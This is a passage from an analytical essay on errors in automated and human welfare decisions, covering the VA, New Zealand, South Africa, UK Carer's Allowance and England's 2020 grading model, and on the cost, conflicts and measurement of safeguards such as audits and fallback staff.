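The newest allegations concern the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reported in November 2026 that VA employees blame an automated tool designed to speed up claims reviews for mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. A member of Congress had passed on similar complaints in July, according to *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026). People who use a tool every day are well placed to notice its mistakes, but not to know how common they are across the department.

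About 83% of claims are free of errors by the VA's own figures, up from a low of about 79% in 2024, according to NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because the number of errors can rise while the error rate falls. For example, an office that goes from deciding 100 claims with a 21% error rate to deciding 130 with a 17% error rate makes about 22 errors instead of 21. The VA may also be undercounting errors. Its reviewers use a limited checklist, and the department's inspector general, whose auditors look for any breach of law or policy, finds more mistakes.

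If errors have risen, automation is only one possible cause. Since January 2025 the VA has lost 2,400 claims processors, brought back compulsory overtime and put staff under heavy pressure to meet targets, while also automating more of the work. A lawyer told NOTUS that overburdened staff have an incentive to think, "AI said it's good, I'll just click approve." This would be automation bias partly caused by workload. The VA could separate the causes by having staff process some claims without automation while working to the same targets. The War Horse notes that accuracy has been below target for more than a decade, since before the current tools were introduced.

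The inspector general has documented in detail a different system, which handles benefits for the survivors of veterans who died from a service-related condition. The software can grant a claim without human involvement but can't refuse one, so it passes any claim it can't grant to staff. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined 160 of about 8,100 automated grants from the year to August 2024. The evidence supported most of the grants, but at least 2% led to improper payments, totalling at least $2.7 million. At least 8,000 had some legal or procedural fault, usually in how the decision or letter described the evidence. The headline of Weston (2026), *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims*, makes this sound much worse than it was, since most of these survivors were entitled to the money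 and received it.

The fault's history is more worrying than its effects. In April 2020, a month before the system went into use, an analyst reported that its decisions weren't listing all the evidence. The VA closed the report the same month and changed nothing, because officials thought the letter and the decision together listed enough. VA OIG found similar errors in decisions made more than five years later. The VA's checks were unlikely to raise the problem again, because its checklist for automated claims covered whether the software had worked as intended and granted the right claims, but not whether the letters met the legal requirements. Reviewers did check the letters for claims decided by staff.

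Staff at the same department also make serious mistakes. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA's Paperwork Problem* (2026), a blog post about another inspector general audit, reports that they mishandled about a third of the sampled benefit reductions, costing veterans at least $16.9 million. VA OIG's *Review of VBA’s Process for System Overrides* (2026) examined staff overrides of the VA's rule-based rating software. Of an estimated 50,800 overrides in six months of 2024, about 5,200 were unwarranted and another 4,700 were warranted but poorly explained. So staff were right to override about nine times in ten, and would probably have done better with feedback. Quality teams used to review overrides, but the VA dropped the review procedure in 2019 and removed these reviews from the teams' duties in 2020.

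### New Zealand's suspended benefits

In August 2026 New Zealanders learned that the Ministry of Social Development had wrongly suspended more people's benefits after a law change, although the prime minister and the responsible minister had said that no one's benefits had been cut. *When the Welfare System Gets It Wrong, an Apology Is Not Enough* (Hickey, 2026) reports that the ministry's own review found thousands of people affected, including some who had done everything required of them. Thousands of pensioners also had problems with a winter heating payment. The minister apologised.

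Hickey thinks increasingly automated administration contributed. But the main public-sector union, the Public Service Association, describes the change as one "processed by real people", even though it has warned about automation. Its *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) blames a law rushed through parliament and a ministry that had lost hundreds of staff. The union has an interest in blaming job cuts, but its admission that people did the processing is more persuasive, because blaming software would have suited it. Automation may still have played a part. For example, if a computer stopped payments whenever a form was still unprocessed on a certain date, the computer and the backlog would have caused the harm together. The union predicts that more automation will make things worse, but on the public evidence, the law change and the backlog explain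 what happened better than automation does.

Hickey also describes bad records that had nothing to do with automated decisions. Over six years, the ministry recorded "not an essential need" as the reason for refusing thousands of food grants. The ministry says that staff chose the wrong code and that the refusals themselves may have been right. Those records would have misled anyone who used them to find out why people were going hungry or to train a model.

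### South Africa's grant checks

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about US$23) a month to people with little or no income. Regulations from April 2022 required people to apply online and often treated the results of automated checks on bank accounts and government databases as final. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) reports that recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, although the government estimated the grant's target group at about 18.3 million people.

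The checks could count any bank deposit as income, including R500 borrowed from a cousin. Appeals were also online, which was little help to people who had struggled to apply that way. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal set the hearing for 25 August 2026.

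The article attributes the fall in recipients to the new digital process, but this is hard to establish because the same regulations lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 a month, which would have excluded many people even if clerks had decided every claim. The regulations also contained the broad definition of income. A clerk would have had to apply it, but could have asked what a deposit was for and told a superior that the definition made no sense.

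### A failure without automation

Officials can make much the same mistake as those who ran Robodebt, even when no software decides claims. Carer's Allowance is a British benefit for people who look after someone for at least 35 hours a week. A carer who earns even slightly over the limit loses all of it. In 2024 the earnings limit was £151 a week and the benefit was £81.90, so someone who went £1 over the limit every week for a year had to repay £4,258.80.

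In November 2025 an independent review by Liz Sayce found that, for about ten years, staff had followed guidance on averaging irregular earnings that didn't match the law. Some carers had repaid money they didn't owe. The error closely resembles the cleaner's problem in the imaginary benefits office, and it lasted about twice as long as Robodebt. Better use of automation might have prevented other debts from growing. The department received automatic alerts from tax records when a carer seemed to be earning too much, but for years it investigated only about half of them.

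### Two early reversals

Some institutions change course quickly. When the pandemic cancelled school exams in 2020, England's exam regulator used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed. On 13 August students learned that the model had lowered almost 40% of A-level grades. Four days later, after protests, the government let students have their teachers' grades instead. The problem came to light at once because everyone got their results on the same day and the results could be compared with the teachers' grades, which also provided a fallback. Welfare claimants, by contrast, receive their decisions separately and in private, and rarely have a second opinion to point to. The reversal was still an imperfect fix, because the share of top grades jumped well above the previous year's and universities had to find extra places.

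In March 2026 the VA dropped a proposal to scan 1.2 million finalised disability claims for signs of fraud after veterans' groups objected, according to MyMilitaryBenefits' *VA Drops 10-Year AI Claims Review Plan After Veteran Backlash*. It now plans to scan only new claims. Veterans succeeded because they heard about the proposal in advance and had organisations to speak for them. But the protest wasn't evidence of whether the software could detect fraud, and an equally strong protest might have stopped a good system.

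### How far cases can be trusted

An official inquiry can establish who knew about a mistake, when they knew and what they did next. The Robodebt inquiry obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). That access, far greater than a journalist or academic usually gets, let it prove that officials had received warnings. Employees' complaints about the VA's tool still need that kind of investigation.

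Inquiries can't show how often automation goes wrong, because governments mostly set them up after disasters. Suppose 200 agencies automate a service, another 200 keep their clerks, and five in each group fail badly. If governments investigate all five automated failures but only one of the others, a reader of the six reports could conclude that automation makes failure much more likely. To answer Perlman's question about what AI is being compared with, someone would have to examine similar agencies that didn't automate, and automated agencies that nobody complained about.

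The cases also can't settle whether AI harms well-run institutions, as Hartzog and Silbey believe it does. Australia's department ignored legal advice, Michigan's agency treated silence as guilt, and the Dutch authority set aside its own lawyer's memo. These failures fit the view that rules and institutional design decide the outcome, but almost any failure would fit that view.

Newer AI could make such mistakes easier or harder to correct. A language model might have detected from the student's payslips that she had stopped working before she claimed. But averaging was a single written rule, so a tribunal could examine it and a court could declare it unlawful for everyone. If a language model misread different cases in different ways, a court would have no single rule to strike down.

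## What each safeguard costs and where safeguards conflict

Random audits, independent reviewers or a tested fallback might have ended some of these failures sooner. But each of these safeguards costs money, and some conflict with each other.

### Where the requirements conflict

Discretion makes feedback harder to read. If clerks at the benefits office always followed the software, a rise in wrong decisions would point to the software. Once clerks depart from it in their own ways, the office also has to allow for who decided what. Suppose 15 clerks decide 500 claims a month without AI, about 33 each, and 5% of the variation in whether a decision is wrong comes from which clerk made it. To find how much evidence the office really has about clerks in general, a statistician would divide the 500 by

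1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of claims per clerk and *ρ* is the 5%. That comes to 2.6, so the office learns about as much as it would from 192 claims if all clerks decided alike. The loss is smaller if the same clerks stay for years, because the office can compare each one with her own earlier record.

Frequent changes also leave less evidence about each version. If auditors check 200 refusals a month and the supplier updates the model every fortnight, they check only 100 from each version. If an update doubled wrong refusals from 300 a month to 600, checking 200 refusals from each version would normally reveal it. With 100, auditors would usually find between 5 and 16 wrong refusals in the old version and between 12 and 28 in the new one, so a count of 14 could come from either. Schweitzer adds that managers of a very adaptable organisation are tempted to reorganise it constantly,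 which weakens its ability to withstand shocks.

Detailed records help auditors but expose private information. The payslips that would let the office repay people also show where they work and perhaps when they were ill. Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, finds that design guidelines contain contradictory requirements, and recommends making work visible only as far as privacy allows. The office could delete payslips after three years, but then it couldn't fully repay the victims of a fault that lasted five years.

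Records can also make staff defensive, as Argyris found. A clerk who thinks her notes will count against her may stop overriding the software, or write down only what is safe. The office could promise never to use the notes to judge her, but then it couldn't use them to decide which clerks deserve more freedom.

An office has to pay spare staff even in years when its software works. A clerk could decide about 213 claims a month by hand. If the software is down for one month in 50, the office pays her for 50 months to get about 213 claims decided on time. That is hard to justify unless she does something useful in the other 49 months, such as auditing.

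### How to spend one post

Suppose the head of claims can afford one more member of staff, who works about 150 hours a month. That is enough time for 75 full audits at two hours each. A quicker audit, in which somebody decides the claim again from the documents on file, might take 45 minutes, so the office could do 200 of those instead. The software wrongly refuses 200 people a month, including 60 with two paydays. Appeals correct 50 of these refusals, which leaves 150 people without their money.

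If the new employee audits 200 of the 3,000 refusals each month, she will find about 13 mistakes, about four of them caused by double paydays. Ten of the 13 people affected would otherwise have gone unpaid. If she reports the double-payday mistakes and a developer fixes the cause after two months, wrong refusals then fall to 140 a month, and about 98 people a month still go unpaid.

If she works on appeals instead, she can shorten the queue and call people who might give up. Suppose half of wrong refusals are then corrected, up from a quarter. Another 50 people a month get their money, starting in the first month, but the fault continues.

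The post could also free clerks to practise without AI. They could decide 200 claims a month by hand, about 13 each. If the office also ran the software on those claims without acting on the results, it would expect only about four wrong refusals and one double payday among the 200.

| One post spent on | Extra people paid in the first year | What the office would learn | What it would probably miss |
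|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | About 540 | Roughly how many refusals are wrong, and the main causes | Whether clerks could take over |
| Appeals | About 600 | What went wrong for people who appealed | Mistakes affecting people who never appeal |
| Practice without AI | None, unless the software fails | Whether clerks can still decide a claim | Most of the software's faults |

Audits and appeals help similar numbers of people, so the order in which the office does them matters more than which one it chooses. Two months of audits followed by ten months of appeals work would help about 820 people, because the repair would keep helping people after the auditor switched to appeals. The office should still continue some audits, or it may not notice the next fault.

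The office could also find this fault much more cheaply by sorting successful appeals by cause. If people with double paydays appeal as often as others, they already account for about 15 of the 50 successful appeals each month, and someone could see the pattern after an hour of sorting. The office should do this before it hires anyone, and use audits to look for faults whose victims don't appeal.

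### What audits cost in practice

Forty-five minutes is a low estimate for reviewing a decision. The best figures on staff time come from SNAP, the American food-aid programme, in which state agencies audit samples of their own decisions. The Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) gives official estimates for 46,418 audits a year of people receiving benefits. Each audit takes about 8.4 staff hours, including three to read the case record and three and a half to investigate in the field. The household also spends half an hour in an interview. According to a companion notice in the Federal Register, states audit another 38,303 refusals and terminations at about 3.15 hours each.

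Together these audits take about 510,000 staff hours a year, or roughly 280 full-time posts, in a programme that helps about 36 million people. If each audit took 3.15 hours, the benefits office's new employee could audit only 48 refusals a month. In more than a third of months, none of the 48 would involve a double payday. A 45-minute audit saves time partly because the auditor trusts the file, so she would miss any mistake that began with a false or missing document.

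An office can get slightly more from its checking budget by checking more where it is least certain. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, developed a method that learns which tasks need more human checking as results come in. It was as accurate as spreading checks evenly, and needed up to 22.7% fewer checks in one comparison but only up to 4.5% fewer in another. At best, the benefits office would need 155 or 191 audits, respectively, instead of 200.

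The choice of software can also affect how much checking an office has to pay for, even when systems have similar accuracy scores. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes that developers report reliability, human workload and running costs together. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites one of its results, in which two systems differed in accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same 76% reliability. For an office handling 10,000 claims a month, at three minutes per review, the difference would be 48 hours a month, or about a third of a post.

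### A rule for setting priorities

An institution that can't afford every safeguard could set priorities by how severe, reversible and visible its errors are. It should spend more on safeguards against more severe errors. If a mistake can't be undone, the institution has to catch it before the decision takes effect. If victims will notice a mistake and can easily report it, a good complaints process may be enough. Otherwise, the institution needs audits.

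Spam filtering needs little spending on safeguards because most mistakes are trivial and the user can move a message back with one click. Users see junk that reaches the inbox but can easily miss a real message in the spam folder, so the provider might send them a weekly list of what it has blocked.

Benefit refusals deserve far more safeguards. The office can pay money back later, but it can't undo an eviction. Audits should come first because many people never learn that the refusal was wrong. Paying the old rate during appeals would also prevent some evictions.

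In emergency triage, where staff decide which patients to treat first, a mistake can kill someone within hours. The hospital should put most of its resources into checks before the decision takes effect, and let a nurse move any patient up the queue without asking permission. It also needs to follow up with patients it sends home, because it may not otherwise hear about those who get worse.

The rule gives no clear answer for a child-welfare hotline. Ignoring a true report can leave a child in serious danger, and the mistake may be discovered only when somebody is hurt. A needless investigation usually does less harm, but it frightens a family, nobody can undo it, and the records may never show that it was a mistake. Investigating every doubtful report would mean ignoring fewer true reports but investigating more families needlessly. The rule can't determine how many needless investigations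 are justified to protect one child.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that a reviewer should also consider whether she can fix a mistake and how much work checking would take. In a test where reviewers could check a fifth of a model's answers, ranking answers by these factors caught about as many errors as ranking them by risk alone. It left less risk after review by one measure, but that result depended on assumptions about which errors a reviewer could fix.

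Canada's federal government already sets safeguards partly by how reversible a decision's effects are. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has four levels, ranging from decisions whose effects are "reversible and brief" to those whose effects are "irreversible and perpetual". Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones.

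Departments find a system's level by answering 65 questions about risk and 41 about precautions. The topics listed in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* do not include whether anyone would notice a mistake. This is a serious gap, because a wrong refusal can be reversed in practice only if somebody finds it.

The scoring also has some odd incentives. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the lowest-scoring option, so ignorance about a risk makes the system look safer. A high enough score for precautions takes 15% off the risk score. That reduction would lower a system with 90 of the 169 possible risk points from 53% to 45%, which moves it down a level and removes the requirement that a human make the final decision.

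### Which indicators to trust

Managers also need to know whether their safeguards work. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest measuring how long reviewers spend on each case, how many deliberately planted errors they catch, how often they override the system, and how long the institution takes to detect a problem and recover. They offer these measures as illustrations and don't claim to have validated them. They also warn that measurement can add to reviewers' work and intrude on privacy.

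Review time is easy to fake, since a clerk can open a file and go to make tea. It is also ambiguous, because an experienced clerk may be quick and a careful one may have a slow computer. The time available is harder to fake. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that real review is possible only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of cases, *L* is the time a proper review takes and *C* is the reviewers' total time. If a proper check takes three minutes, 10,000 claims need 500 hours. An office that gives its clerks 250 hours can't be reviewing every claim properly, whatever the log shows.

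A low override rate may mean that the software is good or that the reviewers aren't checking it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing the override rate with the software's measured error rate, since a person who never overrides a system that makes mistakes isn't really reviewing it. This works for extreme cases, provided the reviewer has seen enough files to have come across some mistakes. But a close match between the two rates is weak evidence of good review. The clerks who overrode the software 178 times when it had made 200 mistakes do well on this test, but 98 of their overrides were wrong. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) likewise warns that a high correction rate doesn't establish good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases as well.

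Planted errors are better evidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people programming with AI agents, distinguishes how carefully participants thought they had checked, what they did to check, and whether they found and fixed a planted error. Only the last of these measures whether checking worked. But managers who want a high detection rate can plant easy errors, and clerks can warn each other about them.

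An institution can also catch a mistake without correcting its cause. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, suggests using planted examples to reveal rubber-stamping. A commenter replied that this would miss institutions that notice a problem but respond slowly, or don't respond at all because they fear legal liability. Kasneci and Kasneci propose a broader test that introduces a controlled fault into a realistic workflow and checks whether the organisation detects, contains and repairs it. The benefits office could give ten invented claimants the same unusual pay pattern, then time how long it takes for the head of claims to hear about the fault.

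Average time to detection has a different weakness, because it leaves out faults that nobody has found. Suppose an office has found nine faults, each after a month. It then starts random audits and finds a tenth that is five years old. The average rises from one month to 6.9 months, although the office has become better at finding its mistakes. Managers should therefore report the age of each fault separately and not punish anyone for discovering an old one.

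All these figures should appear beside the share of cases that somebody checked. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) simulated medical triage by AI agents. A single agent that audited its own work flagged fewer than 1% of its decisions, while a separate auditing agent flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the policy it was checking. When the workload rose, the separate auditor checked far fewer cases but judged them about as well as before, so the quality of finished audits alone would not have revealed the drop in coverage.

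### Who pays and who benefits

The people who benefit from a safeguard are often not the people who pay for it. An auditor who reviews refused claims is paid from the benefits office's budget, and each wrong refusal she finds adds a payment. Audits of granted claims can instead recover money. In SNAP, states spend about 390,000 hours a year auditing payments and 121,000 auditing refusals and terminations, though this is partly because payment audits include interviews and field investigations.

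A new American law gives states a much stronger reason to focus on payments. USDA (2026) announced that SNAP's payment error rate, which counts both overpayments and underpayments, was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year. The federal government has always paid the cost of benefits, but from the 2028 fiscal year, states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of it, depending on their rate (Brookings, *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25*, 2026).

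Wrongly refusing an eligible family doesn't raise that rate. Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026) note in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* that a separate measure covers wrongful refusals but carries no comparable penalty. A state could therefore improve its official accuracy by refusing every doubtful claim, even though more people would go hungry. Bergh and Rosenbaum, who work for a think tank that campaigns against the law, report that some states have already tried to reduce errors partly by making benefits harder to get.

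The law also delays the charge for states with the highest error rates. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in a year and may now owe about $100 million. It would have qualified for a delay if its rate had stayed at 14.33%.

Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have bought technology that uses AI to flag possible problems in SNAP cases. A tool tuned only to lower the payment error rate could do so while increasing wrongful refusals. States that use these tools should therefore watch the separate measure of refusals as closely as the payment error rate.

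Money can also corrupt an audit directly. SNAP used to pay bonuses to states with low or improving error rates. The Department of Justice's *Wisconsin Department of Health Services Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million* describes what one state agency admitted doing on a consultant's advice. When its auditors found an error, they re-examined the case, hoping to overturn the finding. They asked claimants leading questions, discouraged some from cooperating so they could drop the case, and left evidence out of documents that federal officials would see. The agency received three years of bonuses it didn't deserve. The Department of Justice reported that a later settlement with Louisiana was the fifth with a state agency over such practices. Employees in several states had raised concerns. An institution whose income depends on an audit shouldn't decide which errors count.

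### Why safeguards disappear

A safeguard costs money every month, but its value may show only when something fails. Suppose a company spends 3% of its revenue each year on a fallback. Without it, the company would face a one in 20 chance each year of a failure that costs 80% of a year's revenue, an average loss of 4%, so the fallback is worth buying. But a rival without one has a 60% chance of going ten years without a failure, and until one happens it can charge less or show higher profits. The careful company may lose its customers, or replace the managers who chose the fallback, before anyone finds out that those managers were right. Requiring every competitor to keep a fallback would remove this disadvantage.

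Public offices face budget limits even though they have no competitors. The VA stopped its routine reviews of staff overrides in 2020, and only a later audit by its inspector general showed how many of the overrides were unwarranted. In SNAP, the federal government has paid half of states' administrative costs, which include audits. The new law cuts its share to a quarter from October 2026. States will then pay three quarters of an auditor's salary instead of half, just as they need more help finding errors.

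Safeguards can also weaken without anyone cutting them. Suppose the benefits office takes over a neighbouring district and its caseload doubles to 20,000 claims a month, with the same reviewers. The software still gets 2% wrong, but reviewers have half as long for each claim and catch 20% of mistakes instead of 40%. They still catch 80 mistakes a month, but the number they miss rises from 120 to 320. *Flow-by-Flow* warns that institutions respond only to the errors they observe, and the office observes no more errors than before. It could prevent this by tying the budget for checking to the number of decisions, so that it can't take on more claims without paying for more review.
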